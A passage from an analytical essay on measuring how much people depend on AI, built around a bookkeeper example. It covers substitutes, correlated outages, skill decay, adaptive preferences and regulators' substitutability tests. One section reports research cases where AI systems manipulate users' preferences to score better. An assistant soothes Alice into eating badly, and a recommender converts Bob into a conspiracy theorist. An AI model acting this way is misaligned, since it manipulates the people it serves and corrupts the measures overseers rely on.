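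The method works better for dividing a loss that is already known. The bookkeeper's loss without any AI is 0.435, and the credit for preventing it can be divided between the two systems. If A is added first, it prevents the full 0.435 and B then prevents nothing more. If B is added first, it prevents 0.38 and A then prevents another 0.055. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.245 for A and 0.19 for B, which add up to 0.435. B has a sizeable share even if the bookkeeper has never opened it, because it would prevent most of the loss if A were gone. An employer could use these shares to decide how much to pay for a standby licence for B.

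De Luca objects that in such games a player is either in a coalition or out of it. A substitute may well be somewhere in between, for example if it works slowly, serves only some customers or fails whenever the original does.

### When substitutes fail together

If A and B always fail together, they act as a single player. The person's share then falls from 2/3 back to 1/2, the systems' joint share rises to 1/2, and B gives her no protection.

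Most pairs of systems probably fail together only some of the time, but even that makes a large difference. In the earlier example of OR-dependence, two systems with unrelated failures were each out one day in twenty, and both were out on the same day one day in 400. If a fifth of each system's outages instead come from a cloud host that they share, both are out about one day in 86. Each is still out one day in twenty, so a buyer who looked only at each system's own reliability would not notice the difference.

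An analyst can look for several kinds of shared cause:

- **Base models.** Two products with different names may send their requests to the same underlying model. A list of each supplier's own suppliers would show this.
- **Cloud hosts.** Different models may run in the same data centres. This matters most for outages.
- **Training data.** Systems that learned from similar data may make similar mistakes, even if they run on separate machines.
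- **Owners.** One company, or several closely connected ones, may be able to withdraw both systems or change their terms on the same day.

Shared training data needs a different test from a shared host. Suppose systems A and B each choose the wrong tax code for 10 invoices in 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about one invoice. If they are both wrong on seven, B is a poor check on A's work, though it may still be a good replacement when A is offline. Seven shared mistakes don't prove the systems have a common origin, because some invoices may be hard to code.

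Shared ownership matters most when it covers every usable substitute. With four interchangeable systems, each has a Shapley share of 1/20. If two of them merge, the merged system has a share of 1/12, less than the 1/10 the two had together before. If all four merge, their joint share rises from 1/5 to 1/2. De Luca finds the same pattern in a game where four peasants sell their labour to one landowner. When only two form a union, wages rise, but the two members lose and the peasants outside the union gain. When all four join, the wage reaches its maximum. If two of the bookkeeper's four suppliers merge, she still has three independent ways to get her tax return filed, so her exposure changes much less than if all four merge.

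A record of past outages shows better than a list of suppliers whether two systems tend to fail together. If systems A and B were each out on 18 days last year, and 5 of those days were the same, they probably depend on something in common, since chance alone would produce about one shared day. But the record includes only failures that have already happened. A company that owns both systems could withdraw them at once, even after years of unrelated outages.

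Published figures mostly measure supplier concentration. The Financial Stability Board cites a survey of British financial firms in which the three most-used model providers made up 44 percent of the providers firms named in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. This concentration matters to a financial regulator because one provider's failure would affect many firms, but the figures don't show whether a firm that uses two of the three would lose both at once.

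Shared causes can also affect substitutes that don't use AI. Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA* reports that EU financial firms recorded 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. About 29 percent came from failures at outside providers, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal that April produced many reports. A blackout would stop A, B and the bookkeeper's spreadsheet, so the spreadsheet protects her against an AI failure only if she still has power.

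### When a substitute can't serve everyone

The figure of 0.055 assumes that B can serve the bookkeeper. This is reasonable if she is the only customer who leaves A, but much less so if A fails and ten thousand customers need a replacement at once.

Suppose that all of A's users have the same goals and chances as the bookkeeper, and that B can absorb only a fifth of them. The rest work by hand:

average loss = 0.2 × 0.055 + 0.8 × 0.435 = 0.36

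Asking users one at a time would give a loss of 0.055 for each, which is correct if only that user loses access to A. But when A fails for all of them, the average loss is more than six times as large, because every user's answer relies on the same places at B.

| Share of A's users that B can absorb | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.435 |
| One fifth | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.245 |
| Nine tenths | 0.09 |
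| All | 0.055 |

The loss also depends on which goals people use the limited places for. B is only 0.07 better than working by hand for the payroll, but 0.60 better for the loan application. If B's maker could reserve its spare capacity for loan applications, and each goal took up the same amount of capacity, the average loss would fall from 0.36 to about 0.32. Serving customers in order of arrival wouldn't achieve this reduction, because some would use their places for payrolls they could do by hand.

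Capacity limits apply to human substitutes too. An accountant who has time to do the bookkeeper's tax return can't do the returns of a whole town. The bookkeeper's own time is also limited. Suppose each of her four goals takes ten hours by hand and she has twenty hours to spare. If an interviewer asks about each goal separately, she can truthfully say she would manage without A. But if A fails, she has to do all four by hand and has time for only two.

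B's capacity is hard to observe from outside. Its maker knows how much computing power is idle, but may not want to publish this, and may be able to rent more within days. A rival's response times during an outage and the number of new customers it turned away would give some idea of its capacity. The loss in the first hours could be much greater than 0.36, because users who can't get into B may also need time before they can work by hand.

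### Cost, time, quality and practice

A person may have a substitute that she can't afford, can't start using in time or no longer knows how to use. Substitutes therefore count to varying degrees, and each of these obstacles affects the withdrawal loss differently.

The calculation can leave out the money and time spent on switching. If moving to B costs the firm £1,000 and takes the bookkeeper thirty hours of her evenings, but her chance of filing the tax return successfully stays the same, her withdrawal loss doesn't change. An analyst should report the money and time next to the loss, or include a limit on them in the goal.

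Contracts can make some parts of switching suppliers easier. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to include terms on data access, portability, termination and continuity in their contracts with technology suppliers. These terms should help a firm get its data out, but instructions that staff have refined for one model over two years may still work badly with another. Suppliers can also make switching harder. The Financial Stability Board warns that some large companies sell models, cloud services and hardware together, on terms that discourage customers from using anyone else's technology.

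The time it takes to switch matters because many goals have deadlines. Suppose all of the bookkeeper's deadlines fall on the last of twenty working days, and she needs five working days to set up either B or a manual method. If A fails on a random day, she has a one-in-four chance of having too little time left to switch. She would then be stuck with her current plan and a loss of 0.76. Otherwise, she can move to B and lose 0.055. Her expected loss is about 0.23, more than four times the 0.055 she would lose if switching took no time.

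Her lower chance of success with B already reflects B's lower quality. A drop in A's quality is harder to account for, because she may not notice that she needs a substitute. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores loan applicants. As the firm attracts a new kind of customer, the scores become less accurate, but the model still answers every request on time and the monitoring system reports no fault. A rival model, even if ready, would not help until somebody detected the problem. A reliance drill could help estimate how likely somebody is to detect it.

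A substitute can become unusable through lack of practice. Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby argues that it protects them only if they keep enough staff to do the work, and those staff still know how to do it and do it regularly. Otherwise, the firm has what Shelby calls a "fictional" fallback, which is listed in a register but is not a real alternative.

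The bookkeeper's 0.90 chance of running the payroll without AI depends on her old payroll package. Suppose she hasn't opened it for two years, and there is an even chance that it no longer works with current tax rules. If her chance of success is only 0.30 when the package doesn't work, her overall chance is 0.60. Her loss for payroll then rises from 0.09 to 0.39, and her average loss without any AI rises from 0.435 to 0.51. She could find out in an afternoon whether the package still works by running one payroll with it.

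### Open-weight models as rivals

An open-weight model's maker publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The Financial Stability Board notes that such models can make firms less dependent on particular providers. If A's maker goes bankrupt or cuts off the bookkeeper's firm, an open-weight model on the firm's own machines will still work. Its quality as a substitute depends largely on how far it lags behind the best closed models, which customers can usually use only through their makers or a cloud company.

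In 2025 the Financial Stability Board judged that closed models more often performed well and had more users, although some open-weight models were competitive. On 1 July that year, 6 of the top 25 language models on LMArena, a public ranking, had open-source licences. They came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Minimax and Google.

Model rankings are an unreliable guide to how much people depend on AI systems. When a company releases a closed model that beats all the others, open-weight models fall further behind the leader but remain just as good at filing a tax return.

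An open-weight model may be good enough for some of the bookkeeper's goals but not others. People have long used AI to read invoices, and a model some way behind the best may do it just as well. But if her bank starts to expect forecasts that only the newest closed models can produce, an open-weight model won't help her get the loan. The lag between open-weight and closed models therefore does the most harm to people who have taken on work that only the latest models can do. If open-weight models reach today's top level, they will be able to replace today's closed models for that work, though by then people may depend on something newer.

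Open-weight models also give firms less independence when the firms have no hardware of their own. A firm that runs such a model on computers rented from the cloud company that hosts A no longer depends on A's maker, but it still depends on that cloud company. Open-weight models count as substitutes only when the question is about dependence on a single supplier, because a bookkeeper who switches from A to a downloaded model depends on AI in general as much as before.

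### How institutions grade substitutability

Shelby's paper, published in July 2026, offers firms a criticality-substitutability matrix for classifying their uses of AI. One axis is how important the AI is to a service that the firm must keep running. The other is what the firm could do without it, and has three classes:

- **Substitutable:** the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
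- **Degradable:** the firm could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules, and keep disruption within the limit it has set.
- **Irreducible:** the firm has no workable fallback, so the service fails when the AI does.

An important use with no fallback goes in Tier 1, which needs the board's attention and a plan for leaving the provider. Important uses that are substitutable or degradable go in Tier 2, where the firm should rehearse its fallback. Less important uses go in Tier 3 if they are irreducible and Tier 4 if they are substitutable.

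In one of Shelby's invented cases, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers but still has enough contact centre staff to take over. This is a Tier 2 use, but it will move towards Tier 1 if the firm cuts those staff to save money. In another case, a firm has scrapped its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments and uses an AI model instead. This is a Tier 1 use because the firm has no other way to do the work.

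The classes separate rival AI systems from non-AI methods, but the tiers group them together again. To apply the matrix to the bookkeeper, suppose all four goals are important and a fallback is acceptable if it gives her at least a 0.75 chance of success.

| Goal | Chance with B | Chance without AI | Class | Tier | Loss without any AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 0.97 | 0.90 | Substitutable and degradable | 2 | 0.09 |
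| Tax return | 0.90 | 0.40 | Substitutable | 2 | 0.55 |
| Closing the accounts | 0.85 | 0.50 | Substitutable | 2 | 0.40 |
| Loan application | 0.70 | 0.10 | Irreducible | 1 | 0.70 |

The payroll and the tax return are in the same tier, although she can run the payroll without AI and will probably fail to file the return. A firm preparing for a general loss of AI would need to divide Tier 2 by whether the fallback is itself AI. Shelby acknowledges that the matrix is only qualitative and suggests a numerical score for the time and effort a replacement would take. Anyone calculating that score would also need to specify which replacements count.

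The matrix does cover cases where several uses depend on one provider. A firm may use the same outside model for customer service, office tools and checking documents, even if none of these uses is critical on its own. Shelby recommends assessing the provider as a whole, since its failure would affect all the uses at once.

European regulators consider how easily whole companies can be replaced. DORA, which has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial firms running through technology failures. It lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology providers as critical and oversee them directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities collected firms' registers of their technology contracts, then assessed each provider's importance to the financial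 system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it.

Article 31 of the Act divides substitutability into two parts. One is a lack of real alternatives, for example because there are few providers or the technology is complex. The other is the difficulty of moving data and work to another provider, including the cost, time and risk. Both parts concern other providers, so the test measures how hard it is to leave one company rather than how well a bank would manage without that kind of technology.

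In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities designated 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers. They include cloud, data-centre and network providers and financial technology specialists, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. Britain has a similar regime and designated its first four providers in July 2026: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*).

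No company that specialises in AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the EU's list in December 2026, although regulators expected to add one, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Their absence is only weak evidence that banks could easily replace them, because designation also requires a provider to be important to the financial system. A company that few banks depend on may be left off the list even if those banks would struggle to replace it. The cloud companies on the list host many AI systems, so regulators already oversee one likely cause of joint failures.

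The Financial Stability Board suggests several indicators of substitutability for AI services:

- The relative cost and performance of widely used services
- The cost of switching between them and the time it takes
- The number of competing providers of models, hardware, cloud infrastructure and data
- The number of firms that use vertically integrated systems, in which one company supplies several of these layers

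Estimates of switching cost and time would be the most useful of these for calculating a withdrawal loss, and probably the hardest to collect. Public rankings make performance easy to compare, but they are weak evidence of how well a model would handle one firm's tax returns. A count of providers doesn't measure their spare capacity. It can also mislead if several of them use the same cloud host, so the Board separately recommends counting the services that depend on one provider or a closely connected group.

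All four indicators concern other AI services, not staff or older software. But the Board notes that building a generative model in-house would cost most financial firms too much, so they often have to choose between an outside company's model and no generative AI at all. For such a firm, how well it would do without generative AI matters as much as the number of rival models.

The Board's survey from early 2025 also found little evidence that authorities were examining the substitutability of AI services in any depth. Authorities most often monitored dependence on outside suppliers by asking firms how many AI applications they used and to what extent third parties had developed them. An authority could learn more about both kinds of dependence by asking which provider a firm would switch to, how long that would take, whether the firm could deliver the service without any AI, and when it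 had last tried to.

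## What happens to the measures when goals and plans change

The bookkeeper's loss of 0.435 without any AI applies to a single month, in which she has four goals, a certain level of skill and enough time to change her plans. Next year's figure could be quite different even if A stays the same. She may have forgotten how to close the accounts by hand, or she may no longer want the loan. Some of these changes will happen because she uses AI, so an analyst who treats her goals and skills as fixed will miss part of AI's effect.

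### The first day, the first month and the rebuild

Economists distinguish the short run, in which a firm must work with its present staff and equipment, from the long run, in which it can change them. The same distinction applies to dependence. Suppose all AI systems disappear for good. On the first day, the bookkeeper is still following a plan that relies on A. Within a month, she has gone back to spreadsheets and the old payroll package. Over the following year, the firm might hire a tax clerk, buy conventional forecasting software and send the bookkeeper on a course. If this raised her chances of success to 0.95 for the payroll, 0.85 for the tax return and the accounts, and 0.55 for the loan, her average loss would fall to 0.11.

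| Time since all AI disappeared | What can change | Average chance of success | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | Nothing yet | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| After a month | Her own plan | 0.475 | 0.435 |
| After a rebuild | Staff, software and training | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The first-day loss matters most to a regulator who may have to stop a dangerous system without warning, and to a firm deciding what to keep in reserve. The loss after a month is more useful for setting a notice period, because it estimates what people could manage with time to re-plan but no new staff. The loss after a rebuild suits a decision about a permanent ban, although it leaves out the losses during the rebuild and the money spent on it. If the loss fell steadily from 0.435 in the first month to 0.11 in the twelfth, it would average 0.27 over the year, and the firm would also have to pay the clerk.

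The losses from going without AI don't always shrink with time. *AIDA* (2026), which describes a registry of AI outages, examines traders whose programs profit from the order of transactions on a blockchain. Their existing programs kept trading when an AI provider failed, but the developers rely on AI assistants to write and test new ones. An afternoon's outage therefore costs these traders little, but a year without AI could cost them a lot if their old programs stop making money. Anyone who studied only outages would underestimate how much these traders depend on AI.

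For some goals, people may end up better off without AI once they have had time to adjust. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI for either one day or two weeks. The longer break reduced loneliness and increased social contact, even though 84 percent of participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity. But the study recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who would lose her job without it would probably have refused, so the results may not apply to people who depend on AI most.

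Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT allows a comparison between the first few days of a withdrawal and a whole month. In their later study, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers' output rose briefly, but this finding covers only the ban's first four working days, and the rise shrank after the second. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the four weeks of the ban. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4 percent, and that novices' output had gained most from access.

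Perhaps novices did better for a few days without ChatGPT's mistakes and then worse as the weeks went on. But the studies used different comparison countries and different measures of output. Some Italians also bypassed the ban, although Bonabi and colleagues argue that this hardly affected their results. The two studies therefore don't establish how the loss changed over time.

### Skills that fade without practice

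Suppose the bookkeeper uses A for another year exactly as she does now, and never does any of the work by hand.

| Goal | With A | Without AI, today | Without AI, a year later | Loss today | Loss a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Tax return | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Closing the accounts | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Loan application | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
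| Average | 0.91 | 0.475 | 0.34 | 0.435 | 0.57 |

Her average loss without AI has risen from 0.435 to 0.57. Her use of A and her results with it haven't changed. Her loss if only A disappears is still 0.055, because she can switch to B as easily as before. The change wouldn't show in her usage logs or monthly reports, so her employer would discover it only by having her do some of the work without AI.

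*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) calls this kind of hidden loss "capability debt". Managers see steady output, conclude that AI has replaced the skill behind it, and hire or train fewer people. The paper bases its argument on other people's research and doesn't measure how fast skills decline, so the rates in the table are only illustrative.

Rohde is also concerned about apprenticeships, which matter when choosing whom to test. Suppose the bookkeeper retires with her skills intact and her successor has only ever worked with A. Nobody has become less skilled, but the firm's withdrawal loss has grown. Tests that followed the same individuals from year to year would miss this.

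Using AI can also improve people's own skills. According to *AIDA*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that customer-support agents who had learned routines with an AI assistant kept their productivity gains when the assistant was down. Bonabi and colleagues report that Italian programmers' "skill acquisition" fell by 8.4 percent during the ban, but they measured it by the programmers' use of languages new to them. A programmer can produce code in a new language with ChatGPT's help without learning much of it. The finding about support agents is better evidence of learning because they had to work without the assistant.

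### Today's ability or the ability she would have had

So far, the baseline has been what the bookkeeper could do without AI today. Another possible baseline is what she could do today if she had never used AI. Suppose that a further year of practice by hand would have raised her average chance from 0.475 to 0.50. Her loss after a year with A then has two parts:

loss today = gain from using AI + skill lost by using it

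0.57 = (0.91 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.34) = 0.41 + 0.16

Anyone planning for an outage should use the full 0.57, because she would have to file her tax return with the skills she has now. The two parts matter more to someone deciding whether new staff should start with AI. If A's maker advertised 0.57 as the value of its product, it would be including 0.16 that only replaces skills she lost by using it. For the support agents, the second part would be negative, because they had learned from the AI. The colonoscopy study's two comparisons, one between having AI and not having it and one over time, are an attempt to separate these parts.

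The ability she would have had without AI is difficult to estimate. Researchers need to compare her with similar people who don't use AI, and these become harder to find as more people adopt it. "Without AI" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that she alone had never used AI or that nobody had. Her bank may demand a detailed cash-flow forecast only because AI has made such forecasts easy to produce. If nobody had used AI, the bank might accept a one-page estimate, and her chance of getting the loan might be 0.50 instead of 0.10.

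Even a person's current ability without AI may depend on how the researcher tests it. Xu, Velez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains* that an AI failure may impair people's thinking and judgement, in addition to depriving them of the AI's help. If so, the bookkeeper would do worse in a sudden outage than in a test she had expected. An announced test would measure her skill more fairly, but a surprise test would better predict how she would do in an outage.

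### When people stop wanting what they can't get

Suppose a long outage convinces the bookkeeper that she can't file the tax return or win the loan by herself. She gives up both goals, accepts the fine for not filing, and doesn't take the goals up again when A comes back. Only the payroll and the accounts remain, so her loss without AI falls from 0.435 to (0.09 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.245, even though she can't do anything that she couldn't do before.

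The fall could also conceal a loss of skill:

| Goals counted | Skills as they are today | Skills after a year of disuse |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.435 | 0.57 |
| Payroll and accounts only | 0.245 | 0.395 |

If she loses skill and gives up two goals in the same year, her measured loss falls from 0.435 to 0.395. An employer who asked each year about her current goals would conclude that she had become a little less dependent on AI, even though her chance of achieving each of the four goals without it had fallen.

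The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this kind of change in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such wants adaptive preferences, and distinguished their unintended formation from a deliberate effort to change what one wants. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about people in long-term poverty or oppression, who may come to want very little. If these people say they are satisfied, it doesn't follow that they have enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Sen and Nussbaum for the idea that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them.

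A tax return is a much smaller matter, but the same problem arises when researchers count only the goals people still have. The lower figure isn't always misleading. If the firm has saved enough to do without the loan, the bookkeeper has lost nothing by giving up the goal of getting it, and researchers can reasonably stop counting that goal. The withdrawal loss is the same in both cases, so an analyst needs to know why the bookkeeper gave up the goal.

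### Goals that exist because of AI

People can also take on new goals because of AI. Suppose A makes it easy to answer customers in twenty languages, and the firm begins to sell abroad. The bookkeeper now has a fifth goal, which she has a 0.90 chance of achieving with A and no chance of achieving without AI. Her average loss rises from 0.435 to 0.53. The increase reflects a new opportunity, as it did for the shopkeeper who can now run a web shop.

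The opportunity may become a need. If foreign customers provide half of the firm's income after three years, losing them could force it to close, even though it managed well before it had any. The average loss is 0.53 both in the first month and after three years, unless the analyst gives the fifth goal more weight as the firm comes to rely on the income.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys on AI chatbots to Danish employment records. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2 percent. They also found that new AI-related tasks were widespread, but a new task isn't necessarily a new goal. If part of someone's job is to check a chatbot's drafts for errors, that task disappears along with the chatbot, and nobody is worse off when it isn't done. Counting it as a goal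 that only AI can serve would exaggerate dependence.

Other goals outlast the system that created them. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) classifies the ways companies have changed or withdrawn AI companions. The companion service Soulmate shut down, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and Chai limited visible chat histories to 14 days. Someone who talked to one of these companions every night may still want to after it is gone.

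How much such a person depends on the companion varies with how his goal is described. If he wants company in the evening, a friend or another app might provide it. But if he wants to talk to this particular companion, he depends on it strongly by definition, because nothing else could meet that goal. The researcher should therefore ask what he would accept instead, and preferably check later whether it worked. The finding that people were less lonely after two weeks without AI is only weak evidence that he would find company elsewhere, since most of the participants used ChatGPT for work.

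### Which goals should count?

One response to adaptive preferences is to measure a fixed list of important capabilities, whatever people currently want. Nussbaum proposed ten, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. A list for small firms might include filing taxes and raising finance. The bookkeeper's loss would then stay at 0.435 when she gave up two of her goals, and rise to 0.57 when her skills declined.

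A measure based on capabilities can still change with a person's goals unless the list of capabilities, or the value of each one, is fixed. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) defines a person's gain from a new resource as the best outcome she could reach with it minus the best she could reach without it. In Parikh's example, Aditi wants ice cream but lives too far from the shop to walk, so she gains from a new bus line. Because the formula uses her own values, her gain would be zero if she had persuaded herself that she never liked ice cream.

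A fixed list avoids this, but Heitzig and Potham note that a list of fundamental capabilities is difficult to compile. Nussbaum's items are also too general to use directly. "Control over one's environment" may or may not include getting a bank loan, and the result will depend on what the analyst decides. A list can go out of date as well. One written five years ago might leave out selling abroad, even if much of the firm's income now depends on it, and would still count the loan even if the firm no longer needed one.

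Averaging or adding up many possible goals avoids singling out a few as important, and the result doesn't depend on whether the bookkeeper still wants the loan. But Heitzig and Potham's sum gives equal weight to a goal that keeps the firm open and a goal that hardly anyone has. Adding the fifth goal, with its 0.90 chance, raises her loss without AI from 1.44 to 1.75 bits. The loss would rise by the same amount if A's new ability were writing the accounts in rhyme. Measured dependence would therefore grow with almost every new thing AI could do, even if people had no use for it.

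The remaining option is to use the goals a person would endorse on reflection. This is the best way to distinguish the bookkeeper who has given up on the loan from the one who doesn't need it. The researcher could show the bookkeeper that B can draft a forecast, or that a course would teach her to write one, and ask whether she wants the loan after all. If she does, the loan should count as one of her goals.

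Reflection works well when a person has mistaken beliefs about what she can achieve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that reflection doesn't settle what to do when someone's values really change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. Its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it finds that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. On reflection she endorses the change, though it might have horrified her beforehand, so her answer depends on whether the researcher asks her before or after it.

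### Raising a person's measured power by changing what she wants

Alice's assistant succeeded by making her easier to satisfy. A system could improve a measure of dependence in the same way. When the bookkeeper gives up the tax return and the loan, her average chance of success with A rises from 0.91 to 0.945, and her average chance without AI rises from 0.475 to 0.70. A company that had promised a regulator to make its customers less dependent could therefore keep its promise by encouraging them to aim lower. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that judging AI systems by whether they satisfy people's expressed preferences can't separate systems that respect people's agency from those that shape what people want.

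Carroll and colleagues show how strong the incentive can be. In another of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates this at first, so the system loses 100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who likes the material, and the system then gains 100 points each time. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, it scores highest by converting him whenever there are more than two steps. By his original preferences the system should never do this, but by his new ones it always should, so no policy is best by both standards.

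Heitzig and Potham's plain sum gives a system no incentive to change which of the listed goals a person has, because her actual goals don't enter the formula. But they also mention the alternative of weighting each goal by how likely it is, which could bring the incentive back if the system updated the weights as it learned what people want. If the bookkeeper's four goals start with equal weights, shifting all the weight to the payroll and the accounts raises her power with A by 0.10 bits and cuts her loss without AI from 1.44 to 0.76 bits.

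Even the plain sum does not rule out other kinds of influence. If A persuaded her to work every evening and weekend, she might become more likely to reach most of the goals in the set. Her measured power would then rise, even if she would rather have spent the time with her children.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. All eight either encouraged undesirable influence or were so cautious that the system would often do nothing. For example, if a system is judged by the person's initial preferences, it can have an incentive to stop her from changing them.

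The task is easier for an analyst who only wants to measure dependence, because she doesn't have to choose a single set of goals. Similarly, when people's shopping habits change, statisticians who measure inflation can price both the old basket of goods and the new one. The bookkeeper's loss after a year is 0.57 for the goals she started with and 0.395 for those she has kept. A gap of this size is a good reason to ask her why she gave up the other two goals, and whether A had anything to do with it.

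## Measuring dependence when goals and plans cannot be observed

The bookkeeper's losses were easy to calculate because the example gives her goals, how much each one matters, and how well she would do without AI. The people who might want to measure her dependence know much less. Her employer sees finished work, A's maker sees a log of requests, and a regulator may see only the number of licences the firm has bought.

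### What a usage log leaves open

Suppose the log shows that she asked A for a cash-flow forecast on the 3rd, revised it eleven times and exported it on the 9th. The log would be the same whether she needed the forecast for the loan application or made it because the owner likes to see one every month. Losing all AI would cut her chance of success by 0.70 in the first case, but she would lose almost nothing in the second, because the owner would be just as happy with a phone call.

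Her fallbacks don't appear in the log, because she doesn't use them while A works. A bookkeeper whose old payroll package still runs and one whose package has stopped working would leave identical logs, but their payroll losses without AI would be 0.09 and 0.69 respectively.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer goals from behaviour. It represents goals as a reward function, which here assigns a number to each action in each situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, examine how much an observer could learn in very favourable conditions. The observer knows exactly how often a person takes each action, what each action leads to and how much the person discounts the future. The person picks better options more often than worse ones but picks every option some of the time.

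Even this observer can't recover the reward function. Suppose the bookkeeper writes a short forecast every week, using A in 80 percent of weeks and working by hand in the rest. In the simplest version of the model, the difference in value between the two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, so A is worth ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 units more to her. At least two explanations fit:

- She doesn't care about practice. A's advantage of 1.39 comes entirely from sparing her a tedious job.
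- She wants to stay able to write forecasts herself, and the practice she gets by hand is worth 1.8 units to her. Avoiding the tedium must then be worth 1.39 + 1.8 = 3.19 units, or she would work by hand more often.

Being able to manage without AI is one of her goals only in the second case. Cao and colleagues prove that this problem is general. An observer can assign any values to a person's future situations and still find a reward function that produces exactly the observed behaviour. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, the observer has 30 rewards to find, but the person's choices supply only 20 independent numbers.

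We can separate the explanations by watching the same person when conditions change. In the bookkeeper's last week before retirement, practice has no future value. She would use A about 96 percent of the time if she had cared about practice before, and still 80 percent of the time if she hadn't. Cao and colleagues show that two different discount rates, or two sufficiently different environments, are enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that one person who adapts to a changing environment could serve as well as several people in different ones. This is useful because two bookkeepers may have different goals.

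Outages and price rises should reveal something about people's goals because they change the environment, but people's responses can be hard to interpret. Suppose a woman uses AI for payroll and a loan application, the AI fails, and she has time to do only one of the two by hand. Whichever task she neglects will fail. She has a 0.90 chance of success with the payroll and 0.10 with the loan application, so she should choose the payroll unless she cares more than nine times as much about the loan. An observer who sees her choose the payroll therefore learns little about which goal matters more to her.

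Both papers also rely on an idealised model of choice, which the 2022 paper acknowledges real people don't follow. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer learns nothing about how a person would act in states that person can't reach. If A has never failed, working without it is in practice such a state.

### Goals or mistakes?

A deeper problem is that real people also make systematic mistakes, so the same action can fit very different goals. Suppose the bookkeeper sends A's forecast to the bank without reading it. She may want to get home early, in which case not reading it is sensible. She may want the loan but trust A too much. She may even want the loan application to fail, but be so bad at pursuing that goal that she helps the application succeed. The last explanation is absurd, but it also fits what she did.

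Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain behaviour using a reward function, which represents a person's goals, and a "planner", the process that turns those goals into actions, including all of the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

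A small example shows how opposite goals can lead to the same action:

| Explanation | Reward for sending it unread | Reward for reading it first | Planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Sends it unread |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Sends it unread |

Observing her in more environments doesn't help, because the two explanations make the same predictions everywhere. Cao and colleagues solve an easier problem, since they assume the observer already knows how the person turns goals into choices.

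Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that some absurd explanations are simpler than the accurate one, which would have to include the details of a person's biases, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without this conjecture, the point about the minus signs is enough to make simplicity an unreliable guide.

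Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree that someone has made a mistake.

An analyst's assumptions can determine whether a measure of dependence comes out positive or negative. If the analyst assumes that the bookkeeper always acts sensibly, they will conclude from her sending the forecast unread that she wanted to get home early and that A helped her do so. But if she wanted the loan and A's forecast was worse than her own would have been, A made her less likely to get it. An analyst who treats every choice as a sign of what people want will therefore find hardly any over-reliance.

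The difficulty is easy to exaggerate for ordinary work. Even a weak assumption, such as that firms want to pay their staff, rules out most absurd explanations, including that a worker wants the payroll to fail. The problem is more serious for a man who talks to a companion app until three in the morning, because people disagree about whether the app serves his goals or exploits a lapse of control.

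### How much the hidden weights matter

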